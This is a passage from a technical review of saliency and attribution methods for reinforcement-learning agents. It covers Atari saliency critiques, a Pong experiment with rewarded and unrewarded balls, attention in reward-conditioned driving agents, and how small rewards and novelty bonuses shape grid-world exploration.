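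For one of these three, the researchers only collected more maps. For the other two, they changed the game. In one case they added a pellet to Ms. Pac-Man next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it, which supported the suspicion that it had memorised its route. Some of the untested claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

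Atrey and colleagues then tested several such claims, using versions of the Atari games that let them change the state of the game directly. Because the game draws the new picture itself, the agent sees something much closer to ordinary play than it does when pixels are blurred. Their best-known test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must avoid enemies. In the saliency maps, enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats.

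An enemy's saliency depended at best weakly on its distance. With a method that masks whole objects, the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play was weak and varied in direction among the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant. With the blur method, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when close in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but only one still showed a significant (and weak) effect when the experimenters moved them.

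This result undermines the explanation based on nearby threats, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored enemies. An agent that tracked every enemy regardless of distance would also produce a flat line.

Another test by Atrey and colleagues is closer to the problem of distractors. In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the displayed number, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random values. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, typically because it died earlier, and the irregular ones did clear damage. Yet the display's saliency over time was almost the same in every case, so it didn't indicate which changes would hurt the agent's play. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

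### Comparing agents instead of reading single maps

Beylier and colleagues designed their method partly in response to this criticism. They compare agents that trained under different rewards but see almost the same picture, rather than trying to explain a single map. A ball's size and brightness affect its score in both groups, so these features can't easily explain a difference between the groups. The researchers also use the same inputs throughout training, so any change in an agent's profile must come from its weights. They repeat their main measurements with other saliency methods and check the results against behaviour, for instance by recolouring the bricks in Breakout or by making Pong agents choose between two balls.

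Guo and colleagues also used a fixed set of 100 images per game. When they trained five PPO agents on the same game from different random starting points, the agents' maps were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92. Differences between groups of agents are therefore not just accidents of individual training runs, at least when measured with the blur method.

These precautions help keep researchers from reading stories into the maps, but they do less to address a problem with LRP itself. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied the positive-only rule that Beylier and colleagues use. Each step redistributes relevance using only non-negative numbers, which works like repeated mixing, so after enough layers the relevance ends up in nearly the same pattern wherever it started. In a deep image classifier, the map explaining "Persian cat" was almost identical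 to the map explaining "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. Replacing the last layer's weights with random ones also left the maps largely unchanged, even though that layer determines the final answer.

If the same thing happened in a Pong agent, every neuron of the last hidden layer would have nearly the same map, and weighting the neurons by their relevance would make no difference. The profile would then describe what the early layers pick out of the image, not what the agent uses to choose an action. Keeping the inputs fixed doesn't rule this out, because training changes the early layers too, and two groups of agents could have different profiles for that reason alone.

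The effect may be milder in Pong because relevance passes through only four layers between the last hidden neurons and the pixels. Three of those layers are convolutional, and Sixt and colleagues showed that the mixing is slower in convolutional layers, although they tested image classifiers, not game-playing agents. Randomising the last layers of a trained Pong agent and measuring how much its profile changes would test this directly.

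### When the methods disagree

Repeating a measurement with a second method is most convincing when the two methods could have disagreed, and methods often do disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each defines importance differently.

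Beylier and colleagues found large differences between attribution methods in their Pong games. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur methods all assigned more than 60% of the relevance to the background, while LRP assigned more to the labelled objects than any of the other three. They took this as a reason to use LRP as their main method.

A map that concentrates on objects is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Some relevance on the background is expected. In the blur method, the blur keeps about 60% of its full strength five pixels from its centre, so blurring the background close to a ball also blurs the ball. A gradient on an empty pixel can also be meaningful, because it describes how the agent's output would change if that pixel became brighter, as it would if the ball were there. LRP's positive-only rule, by contrast, favours strongly active neurons, and bright objects often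 activate these neurons.

The comparison between the two balls was more consistent across methods than the absolute scores were. With all four methods, agents trained with an unrewarded second ball attended more to the rewarded ball, although the gap was clearest with LRP. The other three methods assigned much more attention to the agent's score display than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that this is because their maps are less sharp, so some of the paddle's saliency may spill over onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. Similarly, in Breakout, SmoothGrad assigned more importance to the bricks in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, but all four methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

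The alternative methods provide less independent confirmation than their agreement suggests, because they measured something slightly different. Beylier and colleagues applied them to the activations of the last hidden layer without weighting neurons by their relevance to the output. A ball that strongly affects a neuron would therefore still score highly even if that neuron has no effect on the action. These repetitions support the claim that the last hidden layer responds to the unrewarded ball, but they are weaker evidence about whether the agent acts on it.

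### What a score on a distractor means

With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a non-zero score on a distractor means that, on the chosen inputs, the method attributes some of the activity of the neurons behind the network's output to the object's pixels. The score can be non-zero even if the object has no effect on the output.

Suppose a small network has two positive inputs, $x$ for the rewarded ball and $d$ for the distractor. One neuron computes $x+d$, another computes $d$, and the output is the first minus the second. The output therefore equals $x$, and its gradient with respect to $d$ is zero. But the positive-only rule ignores the subtracted neuron, gives all the relevance to the $x+d$ neuron, and divides it between $x$ and $d$. If the two inputs are equal, the distractor gets half the relevance. A simpler network that passed $x$ straight to the output would behave identically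 and give the distractor none. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes the rule's general weakness that two networks computing the same function can get different relevance maps.

The score also needs a baseline, because Guo and colleagues found that untrained networks already respond to visually striking parts of the image. The untrained networks' maps had a correlation of 0.17 with a model of where human players look, compared with 0.32 after training. During training, objects associated with reward became more salient and irrelevant ones less so. A distractor's score after training may therefore be left over from the initial response, or the agent may have learned to respond to it. Measuring the same agent on the same inputs before and after training helps to distinguish these explanations, although one object's share can also change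 because attention to another object changed.

A saliency map doesn't show what the agent uses the distractor for, even if the distractor's score is large and grew during training. Sarpong and Commey point out that most such methods measure association relative to some reference, not the effect of changing a feature.

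## The Pong experiment with rewarded and unrewarded balls

To study how agents' attention relates to their play, Beylier and colleagues wrote three versions of Pong that look almost alike, trained agents on each, and made the agents choose between two balls. They presented the experiment at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and published a fuller account in 2025. Agents attended most to the ball that their reward favoured, but other differences between the versions could also explain their attention and play.

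### The three versions of the game

All three versions keep the two paddles, the walls and the score displays of ordinary Pong. Ball 1 (B1) is the ordinary ball and brings the same rewards in each version. Ball 2 (B2) appears in only two versions.

| Version | Balls | How B2 moves | Reward from B1 | Reward from B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | B1 | not present | +1 when it gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent | not present |
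| Distractor | B1 and B2 | bounces off the walls and both paddles | same as Baseline | none |
| Dual | B1 and B2 | bounces off the walls and the agent's paddle, but passes through the opponent's paddle | same as Baseline | +1 when the agent hits it, −1 when the agent misses it |

In the two-ball versions, both balls start in the middle of the screen at each serve. They travel toward the same side, which the game picks at random, but one goes up and the other down. The game serves again only when B1 gets past a paddle. The opponent's program keeps its paddle level with B1 and does not react to B2.

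Beylier and colleagues chose this serve to make the agent choose which ball to hit first. Each ball moves 4 pixels sideways and 2 pixels up or down per frame. The screen is 84 pixels wide, so a ball takes about ten frames to reach a side, and the two balls arrive roughly 40 pixels apart, much more than a paddle's length. The paddles also move 2 pixels per frame, so a paddle that starts level with the middle can keep up with either ball, but only if it starts moving in the right direction almost immediately.

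All agents used A2C with identical settings. The researchers measured the final attention profiles of 50 agents per version and followed ten per version through training. In the 2025 paper, they also gave 20 agents per version the ball preference test.

### How attention developed during training

In all three versions, attention went first to the score displays, then to the moving ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to the agent's own paddle. Early in training, objects that look alike, such as the two balls, had nearly the same attention profiles, but the differences grew as training went on. Attention to the agent's own paddle rose at about the time the agent's results improved.

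The 2024 version of the study, which followed combinations of objects, instead describes an initial "noise" phase with attention spread across many objects. Attention then moved in the same order, from the balls to the opponent to the agent. The starting points may differ because the 2025 profile sums relevance, which favours large objects such as the digits of the score. Early attention to the score displays may also predate any learning, as Guo and colleagues' results with untrained networks suggest.

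Beylier and colleagues checked whether the phases came in the same order across agents. They counted a phase as started when any of its combinations first exceeded 25% of that combination's maximum, and expressed this moment as a percentage of the time the agent took to reach its best score. The order was consistent across the ten agents in each version.

One proposed explanation is that the agent's attention follows the association between an object's movements and the reward. The ball's movement is most obviously connected to reward because points depend on where the ball goes. The opponent's movement also predicts reward because its program is built to score. The agent's own paddle is less connected to reward at first because an agent that cannot yet play rarely changes the outcome by moving.

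This explanation fits the order, but the three versions don't test it directly, since none of them changes how closely the opponent's or the agent's movements correlate with reward. The timing also doesn't show that attending to its own paddle made the agent play better, because the same changes in the network's weights could have both improved its play and shifted its attention.

In the two-ball versions, the position of the opponent's paddle also shows which ball is B1, because the paddle stays level with it. An agent that has trouble telling the balls apart could therefore benefit from tracking the opponent's paddle.

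### The final attention profiles

At the end of training, Baseline and Distractor agents attended more to B1 than to any other ball on the screen, while Dual agents attended more to B2, though only slightly according to the 2024 version of the study. In both versions, Distractor agents kept some attention on B2.

The researchers then tested whether the Distractor and Dual profiles formed separate groups. They left out Baseline agents, whose game has no B2. The test, called analysis of similarities, calculates how different every pair of agents' profiles is and ranks the pairs from most to least similar. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs. It then computes

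$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{M/2}$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs with one agent from each version, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs from the same version, and $M$ is the number of pairs. $R$ is close to 0 if the version makes no difference and equals 1 if every mixed pair is less alike than every same-version pair.

The result was $R = 0.97$, which means that a randomly chosen mixed pair is less similar than a randomly chosen same-version pair about 98.5% of the time. Differences between individual training runs are therefore small compared with the difference between the versions.

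To calculate a p-value, the researchers shuffled the version labels 99 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an $R$ at least as high as the real one. The real arrangement counts as one of the 100 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/100. They obtained this value, $p = 0.01$, so none of the 99 shuffles gave an $R$ as high as the real one. More shuffles could have produced a smaller p-value.

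The test compares whole profiles, which also include both paddles and both score displays. It therefore confirms that the two games produce different patterns of attention, but not that the balls account for the whole difference. For example, dual agents also attended more to the score displays, which helps to separate the groups.

### Making the agents choose

The forced-choice test, called the Dual Ball Discrimination Test, checks whether attention to a ball is associated with playing it. Beylier and colleagues generated 100 trajectories with different starting positions and velocities. In each one, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, but the gap between them is longer than the paddle, so the agent can hit B1, B2 or neither.

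Agents mostly hit the ball that their profiles favoured, which was B1 for Distractor agents and B2 for Dual agents. Distractor agents also hit B2 on some trials, though it earned them no reward, and the researchers concluded that these agents had not learned to ignore it completely. The papers plot the preferences but don't give percentages in the text, so it is hard to say how often a typical Distractor agent chose B2.

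Attention and choice agree most clearly across versions of the game, where both changed together. But this does not show that one caused the other, since the two-ball games could have affected each separately. Comparing Distractor agents with one another would be more informative. If those with more attention on B2 also hit it more often, attention would predict behaviour even among agents trained under the same rules.

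In the 2024 version, preference is the number of hits on B1 divided by the number of hits on either ball, so trials where the agent misses both balls don't affect the score. An agent that hits B1 80 times and B2 20 times scores 0.8. An agent that hits B1 40 times and B2 10 times and misses both balls on the other 50 trials also scores 0.8, although it plays much worse. Some hits on B2 could also be accidents, if the paddle fails to reach B1 and happens to be where B2 arrives.

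### Baseline agents as a comparison

Baseline agents also took the test, although they had never seen B2 in training. They are a useful reference for the Distractor agents because they have had no chance to learn that only one of the two balls matters. The balls look almost the same in greyscale, so a network that has learned to follow a white ball will probably respond to the yellow one as well. Unless a Baseline agent has some other reason to favour one ball, it should hit each about equally often.

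A Distractor agent that hits B2 less often than a Baseline agent has presumably learned something from playing with an unrewarded ball, even if it has not learned to ignore it. If the two hit B2 equally often, training with B2 taught the Distractor agent nothing that shows up in this test. If the Distractor agent hits B2 more often, training with B2 may have increased the ball's influence on it. The papers include the Baseline agents in the plot but don't give percentages for them either, so the size of the difference is unclear.

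Another weakness of the comparison is that Baseline agents have never seen two balls before, so they might make more mistakes on the test simply because the second ball disrupts their play. Counting the trials on which agents missed both balls would help detect this.

### Swapping the colours

Beylier and colleagues trained 20 new agents per version with the colours of B1 and B2 swapped, to test whether the agents preferred a ball for its colour. Distractor agents still attended more to B1, and Dual agents still attended more to B2. According to the 2025 paper, the swap also did not change which ball agents chose in the forced-choice test.

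Agents learned to favour the ball with the right role whichever colour it had, so a built-in preference for white or yellow cannot explain the results. A trained agent may still use colour, however. An agent trained with a white B1 could pass this check by learning to follow the slightly brighter ball, and an agent trained with a yellow B1 could pass by learning to follow the slightly darker one.

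One could test this by swapping the colours only after training. An agent that then switched to B2 would have been identifying B1 by its brightness, while one that kept playing B1 must have been using movement, the opponent's position or something else. This matters for the Distractor agents because an agent that has learned to play only B1 may still hit B2 when it cannot tell the balls apart.

### The displayed score affected the choice

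In the 2024 profiles, Dual agents attended more to the two score displays than Baseline and Distractor agents did. To test whether the displays affected play, Beylier and colleagues gave each of the 50 Dual agents the forced-choice test with every combination of displayed scores from 0 to 20 for the opponent and from 0 to 40 for the agent. Each of the 861 combinations used the same 100 trajectories, for a total of 86,100 trials per agent.

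The displayed score changed which ball the agents chose, even though the balls moved exactly the same way each time. The effect differed between agents, and the researchers found at least five groups based on how the agents' preferences varied with the score.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because the researchers standardised each agent's results before comparing them, which removed differences in how much the agents' preferences varied. The resulting maps show at which scores an agent leaned toward B1 or B2, but a preference that changed by two percentage points can look the same as one that changed by forty.

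The score display is a distractor in ordinary Pong, but in Dual the score may affect the best choice. The range of scores in the test suggests that a game ends when the opponent reaches 21 points or the agent reaches 41. If so, missing B1 when the opponent has 20 points ends the game, and the agent loses the chance to earn more from B2. Earlier in the game, missing B1 gives the opponent a point, but play continues. An agent could therefore have good reason to take more care not to miss B1 as the opponent approaches 21.

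If all the agents had learned this, their preferences should have changed similarly with the score. The variety of patterns suggests that at least some had learned less useful associations, perhaps between certain digits and what tended to happen at that stage of their training games. Many of the 861 combinations would also be rare in normal play. An agent that scores regularly will seldom be losing 20 to 0, so its choices at that score may be a poor guide to how it usually plays.

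### What changed besides the reward

The three versions look similar but differ in more than whether B2 brings reward. The rules of the two-ball games suggest other reasons an agent might attend to B2 or play it.

B2 passes through the opponent's paddle in Dual but bounces off it in Distractor, so the difference between the Distractor and Dual profiles could come partly from how B2 moves. The effect may be small, because the opponent stays level with B1 and is rarely in B2's path. But the description of the game does not specify what happens to B2 after it gets past a paddle in Distractor. If B2 leaves the screen until the next serve in Distractor but returns in Dual, Distractor agents see much less of it than Dual agents do.

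**B2 shows where B1 is.** Since the balls start together and move vertically at the same speed in opposite directions, their heights mirror each other. If $H$ is the height of the playing area and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the heights of the balls, then

$$y_1 + y_2 = H$$

If the balls start at a height of 40 in a playing area 80 pixels high and B1 rises to 55, B2 falls to 25. This relationship still holds after the balls bounce off the top and bottom walls, because both reach a wall at the same time. It also holds after a ball bounces off a paddle, if the paddle reverses only the ball's horizontal direction. B1's height can then be calculated from B2's as long as B2 remains on the screen.

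B2 is therefore a duplicate input, which Jong and Stone's definition does not handle well. Training can strengthen the agent's reliance on such an input even though B1 alone is enough. B2 may be particularly useful just after the serve, when the agent must quickly work out B1's direction.

The intervals between attention measurements in the 2025 paper are consistent with B2 helping agents learn. The researchers chose these intervals partly by how long the score took to start rising, and they used longer ones for Baseline (230) than for Distractor (85). This suggests that Distractor agents improved sooner, but the intervals are only a rough guide to learning speed and may have differed for other reasons.

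The mirror relationship could explain why Distractor agents attend to B2, but it does not easily explain why they hit it. An agent that uses B2 to find B1 should move to the opposite height, not to B2 itself. In the forced-choice test, the balls start from varied positions, so the mirror relationship may not hold, and such an agent might miss both balls. The 2024 measure of preference excludes trials in which this happens.

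**Agents in Distractor can usually play B2 without losing points.** An agent loses a point only if it misses B1, so it can hit B2 while B1 is on the other side of the screen, as long as it gets back in time. A policy that does this earns as much as one that never touches B2, so the reward doesn't favor either policy. Beylier and colleagues report that Distractor agents reached an optimal score despite not ignoring B2, and they suggest changing the environment or the reward to address this.

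The forced-choice test is different because an agent that hits B2 misses B1. The same is true of the first hit after a serve toward the agent, when the balls arrive too far apart to hit both. Agents with an optimal score must have learned to choose B1 nearly every time after such serves, so their hits on B2 in the test probably come mainly from trajectories unlike the usual serve. If so, the result is partly a failure to apply a learned preference in unfamiliar situations, not just a habit left over from normal play.

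Dual changes how much reward B2 gives and how often. B1 gives a reward only when a rally ends, while B2 gives +1 or −1 every time it reaches the agent's side. If both balls reach the agent five times in a rally, B2 produces five rewards and B1 at most one. More frequent feedback could make B2 easier to learn about, even if the total reward available from the two balls were equal.

The immediate rewards also favour B2, by one point, when the agent can reach only one ball. Hitting B1 and missing B2 brings −1, while hitting B2 and missing B1 brings 0 (+1 for the hit and −1 for the miss). In Distractor the immediate rewards favour B1, because hitting B1 brings 0 and hitting B2 brings −1. The two groups' opposite preferences are what one would expect from agents that respond to these rewards, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of being rewarded for B2 from the effect of being rewarded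 more often.

### Variants that would separate the explanations

Beylier and colleagues' experiment gives good evidence that changing the rules for B2 changes both agents' attention and their play. To explain why Distractor agents still respond to B2, researchers need versions of the game that differ in one respect at a time. The proposals below start from the existing versions. Researchers would need to compute all the attention profiles on the same frames, because changing how B2 moves also changes the frames agents normally see.

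| Change | Question | What the results would mean |
|---|---|---|
| In Distractor, let B2 pass through the opponent's paddle and return exactly as in Dual, still without reward | Does movement explain part of the difference between Distractor and Dual? | If the profiles stay the same, the difference comes from the reward. If they become more like the Dual profiles, movement contributes. |
| In Distractor, give B2 its own random starting position, direction and speed | Do agents use B2 to locate B1? | If attention to B2 falls, its usefulness as a guide to B1 was probably one cause. If attention stays the same, another cause is more likely, such as B2's resemblance to B1. |
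| In Distractor, subtract a small amount of reward for each hit on B2 | Do agents play B2 because doing so is free? | If they stop hitting B2, the lack of a cost was probably the reason. They may still attend to it in order to avoid it, and B2 would then no longer be a distractor. If they keep hitting it, they may be unable to tell the balls apart. |
| In Dual, make B1 pay +1 per hit and −1 per miss, and start a new serve when either ball gets past the agent | Do agents prefer B2 because it pays more often? | If the preference disappears, the original payment scheme or serve rule caused it. Changing each separately would show which. If the preference remains, B2's movement is a likely cause. |
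| Give trained Distractor agents the forced-choice trajectories with B2 absent | Does B2 draw the paddle away from B1? | If the agents hit B1 more often, B2 had been interfering. If they hit it less often, they may have relied on B2 to find B1, or the missing ball may have disrupted their play. If the paddle moves as before, the hits on B2 were accidents. |
| In Distractor, make B2 much darker than B1 | Do agents mistake B2 for B1? | If hits on B2 disappear, mistaken identity is the likely explanation. If they continue, agents play B2 even when they can easily distinguish it. |

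## How changes to the reward move attention between objects

When Beylier and colleagues attached a reward to the second ball in Pong, agents' attention moved to it, although other rules changed too. Researchers have also varied rewards in driving, grid-world and exploration tasks. Working out what an agent gains by tracking an object under each reward makes these cases easier to compare.

Let $d$ be the object's state and $x$ everything else the agent sees. An agent that sees $d$ can pick the best action for each value of $d$. An agent that doesn't must pick one action for all the values that could go with $x$. The gain from seeing the object is the difference in expected return:

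$$G(d)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{d\mid x}\max_a Q^*((x,d),a)\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}_{d\mid x}\,Q^*((x,d),a)\Big]$$

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. The gain is zero if the same action is best whatever the object does, a condition Jong and Stone call policy irrelevance. It is also zero if $x$ already shows where the object is. A new reward changes $Q^*$ and so can change the gain, but a change in the environment can also change it under the same reward. The formula describes a perfect player, and a trained network may still give weight to objects whose gain is zero.

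### A continuous penalty for near misses

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared three simulated driving agents that had the same network design and training data but different rewards. The "basic" reward subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light. The "minimal" reward also adds 0.2 for each step of forward progress and subtracts 0.2 for being off the planned route. The "complete" reward keeps all these terms, adds 0.2 for comfort, subtracts 0.1 for speeding, and subtracts a penalty for near misses:

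$$0.2\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until the agent's car would hit another road user if neither changed speed or direction. At a TTC of 0.75 seconds, the penalty is 0.1 per step. The simulator runs ten steps a second, so a full second at that TTC adds up to the same penalty as a collision.

Removing a near-miss penalty can eliminate a driving agent's gain from watching other cars. Suppose another car cuts in on one occasion in ten. Each time, the agent loses 0.5 in near-miss penalties if it ignores the car, whereas braking always loses 0.1 in progress. An agent that can't see the other car does best by never braking, and loses 0.05 on average. An agent that can see it brakes only when necessary and loses 0.01 on average, so seeing the car increases average reward by 0.04. If the penalty is removed and ignoring a car that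 cuts in carries only a 2% chance of a crash, with an average loss of 0.02 each time, braking loses more than it saves. Neither agent then brakes, and seeing the car brings no gain. Watching other cars is still worthwhile under the minimal reward in more dangerous encounters, but there are fewer of these.

Attention in this study means the network's attention weights, not a saliency score. The network receives 280 items, such as points on the road and waypoints on the planned route, and its first layer divides a fixed total of weight among them. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged these weights and summed them by category. The sums show how much weight the first layer gives each category, but the researchers do not claim that this explains the agent's decisions.

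They ran the minimal and complete agents on the same 50 recorded traffic scenarios, for up to eight seconds each.

| Category | Share of the 280 items | Attention, minimal reward | Attention, complete reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road points | 71% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Route waypoints | 4% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Other road users | 14% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Own car and traffic lights | 11% | 19.6% | 25.9% |

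The last row is 100% minus the other three. The complete agent gave other road users about a third more attention than the minimal agent, an increase of only 1.4 percentage points. It gave route waypoints 17 points less, and most of that went to the road, the agent's own car and the traffic lights. Both agents received the same reward for following the route, and one share can fall just because others rise, so the lower share for waypoints doesn't mean the complete agent had less reason to follow the route.

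The study's main claim is about calm phases, when the time-to-collision is above 2.4 seconds. The near-miss penalty doesn't apply in these phases, because it starts at 1.5 seconds. Watching other cars can still help, since an agent that notices a car early has time to avoid the penalty. Of the 50 scenarios, 26 had enough calm time for both agents. In 16 of these, the complete agent gave other road users more attention than the minimal agent did, by 151% on average.

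That average leaves out the other ten scenarios, in which the gap was absent or reversed. If the agents did not differ and each scenario were a coin toss, 16 or more of the 26 scenarios would show the gap about one time in six. Very small starting values also push the average up. In one scenario attention rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, which counts as a gap of 564%, while in another it rose from 7.7% to 14.4%, a gap of only 86%.

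Benabdelouahad and colleagues add that the two agents did not face identical stimuli. They drove differently, so they soon saw different scenes and met different risks. The first moment of each run may be an exception, because every run starts with one second of recorded driving, after which both agents should see the same scene. The researchers report that the gap was already present then. Comparing the agents only at this first step in all 50 scenarios would be a fairer test.

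Even with identical scenes, the comparison couldn't isolate the near-miss penalty. The complete reward also includes comfort and speed terms, and discouraging hard braking could also lead an agent to watch the traffic ahead. The attention results come from only one trained agent per reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete agent themselves and got the other two from another team, though they gave all three the same starting seed and treat the reward as the only remaining difference. Training several agents per reward would show how much attention varies between training runs.

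In the 16 scenarios where the complete agent reacted most clearly, both agents attended more to other road users when risk was high. The complete agent's attention to them rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk, and the minimal agent's rose from 2.5% to 4.6%. In five scenarios, risk and attention had a strong positive correlation for the complete agent but a negative one for the minimal agent. The researchers suggest that the minimal agent, which has no near-miss penalty, looks at the road to plan an escape. The two cars had taken different paths by then, so the opposite correlations may also reflect different situations.

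Other road users matter under all three rewards, so they are never distractors. The route waypoints come closer to being distractors under the basic reward, which does not reward following the route. The basic agent gave them 7.1% of its attention, far less than the minimal agent's 33.5% but still twice their share of the items. The waypoints may have helped it stay on the road. The 7.1% figure is rough because it comes from only three scenarios, and the agent crashed in two of them.

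### A reward that depends on different things over time

The main source of an agent's reward can change during training even when the reward function stays the same. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to park a remote-control car by moving a joystick with a simulated 26-muscle arm. The agents received camera images and proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. Early in training, most of the reward came from moving the hand towards the joystick. Once the agents could reach it, the reward came increasingly from parking the car in the marked area.

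The agent attended more to proprioception during the reaching stage, then shifted its attention towards vision as parking began to earn reward. We would expect this if attention follows the value of information. The joystick is always in the same place, so an agent that knows its joint angles can reach it without looking. But it can't tell where the car is from its joint angles, so it needs vision to park.

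The three agents went through these stages in the order they learned the skills, so the shift could reflect growing skill in general rather than the source of the reward. Starting some agents with the hand already on the joystick would test this. If the source of the reward matters, their attention to vision should rise from the beginning. Another group could earn reward only for reaching, and these agents should not later shift to vision.

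In a second task from the same study, attention moved without any change to the reward. When a screen shows a colour, the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. If the buttons stay in fixed places, the agent needs to see the screen but not the buttons, because it can learn where they are and reach them using only its joint angles. Beylier and colleagues compare this to muscle memory. They then trained ten other agents on a version in which the button positions shifted randomly by 10 cm, so the agents could no longer tell from the arm's position where to press.

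After 50 million steps, the ten agents trained with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons than the ten trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). The paper calls the test paired, but the p-value and effect size are consistent with an unpaired test on two groups of ten, which is the right test for this design. The gradient method also showed higher attention to moving buttons.

The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons, so attending to the right object didn't make them good at the task. Incomplete learning probably doesn't explain their higher attention, because attention to vision grew during training in the fixed-button task, and agents that had simply learned less should have attended to vision less. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test the muscle-memory explanation directly, by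 showing whether they still press the old positions.

In the fixed-button task, an agent can come to neglect an object it is rewarded for pressing, because other inputs carry the same information. Low attention to an object therefore doesn't mean that its reward is weak.

### A small reward in the wrong place

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes a grid world called ROOM, with four rooms and a goal in the top-right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it moves right while at the goal. It gets either 0 or 0.01, depending on the version, each time it moves up while on a certain square in the bottom-left room. The dissertation calls this square a distractor only when it carries a reward, whereas this report uses the term for objects that carry none. Episodes last 30 steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and 5% of moves go in a random wrong direction.

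Leaving those stray moves aside, an agent that takes $n$ steps to reach a place paying $r$ per step, and stays there until step $H$, collects

$$r\,\frac{\gamma^{n}-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

With the small reward $m$ steps away and the goal $n$ steps away, the agent should prefer the small reward if

$$0.01\,(\gamma^{m}-\gamma^{H})\;>\;\gamma^{n}-\gamma^{H}$$

In ROOM this never holds if the agent can reach the goal in time. An agent that starts on the small square and collects reward there for all 30 steps gets a return of 0.26, while collecting the goal reward once, on the last step, is worth 0.75. The table shows how other rules would change the comparison.

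| Rules | When the small reward is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 30 steps, discount 0.99 (as in ROOM) | Never, if the agent can reach the goal in time |
| No time limit, discount 0.99 | When the goal is more than 458 steps further away |
| No time limit, discount 0.9 | When the goal is more than 43 steps further away |
| No time limit, discount 0.99, and the goal pays once and ends the episode | Always, for an agent already on the small square, because staying there is worth $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$ |

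The last case is easy to create by accident. An agent that can collect a small reward forever gets the most reward by ignoring the goal, even if the small reward is only a hundredth of the main one and might seem negligible to the designer.

In ROOM the small reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and any harm comes from what the agent finds first. Suppose the small square is 4 steps away and the goal is 12. Going to the small square and staying there is worth 0.22, while going to the goal and staying there is worth 14.7. An agent still learning the way to the goal should therefore try for it if its chance of getting there is above about 1.5%. If the agent doesn't yet know to stay at the goal and collects the reward only once, the required chance rises to about 25%. An agent early in training may well have a lower chance than that, so it can settle on the small square.

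The dissertation tested several methods that add an extra reward during training to speed up learning. Three of them learn this reward from the agent's own experience. The dissertation's own version raises the extra reward for actions that did better than the agent's average. This can backfire if the agent has found only the small square, because the actions that beat its average are then the ones that lead to it.

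Another method pays a bonus for rarely visited squares. With the dissertation's settings, a square visited $k$ times earns a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}}$$

The agent therefore earns a bonus of 1 for visiting a new square, a hundred times the small reward, and the bonus drops to 0.01 only after about 10,000 visits. Until then, it gives the agent a strong reason to go elsewhere. The dissertation's proposed method, ExploRS, adds both this bonus and the learned extra reward.

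In ROOM, agents trained with ExploRS did well compared with the alternatives, whether or not the square gave a reward. The dissertation plots these results over 20 runs but gives no numbers in the text. It describes the other methods' failures more specifically in two further tasks. In a corridor with a small reward in the wrong direction, the three methods that only learned an extra reward could fail or settle on a worse policy. In a task where the agent had to fetch the correct key, a small reward for reaching the goal without that key made these three methods do worse than training with no extra reward.

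A theorem about a simplified corridor shows why combining the learned extra reward with the bonus can help. If the goal is 20 squares from the start and the corridor runs 40 squares in the wrong direction, an idealised learner with no extra reward needs at least $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, steps on average to learn the best policy. A learned extra reward alone doesn't improve this bound, because the agent must first find the goal by chance. With only the bonus, the learner needs 1,240 steps, and with both it needs at most 62. The wrong direction is a dead end with no small reward, so the theorem covers wasted exploration but not cases where a small reward draws the agent away from the goal.

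ROOM tests agents' behavior rather than their attention. Its agents store a separate score for every combination of square and action, and they have no visual input in which to pick out objects. An agent whose network takes the whole room as input might respond to the small square even while heading to the goal.

### A bonus for novelty

Bonuses for novelty can also turn a distractor into a source of reward. One common kind pays the agent for failing to predict what it sees next. If $\hat s$ is the prediction and $s'$ the actual observation, the bonus is $\lVert s'-\hat s\rVert^2$. Its average splits into two parts:

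$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s'-\hat s\rVert^2=\lVert \bar s-\hat s\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s'-\bar s\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average of what could come next. Learning shrinks the first part, because predictions move closer to this average. The second part is randomness, which learning cannot remove.

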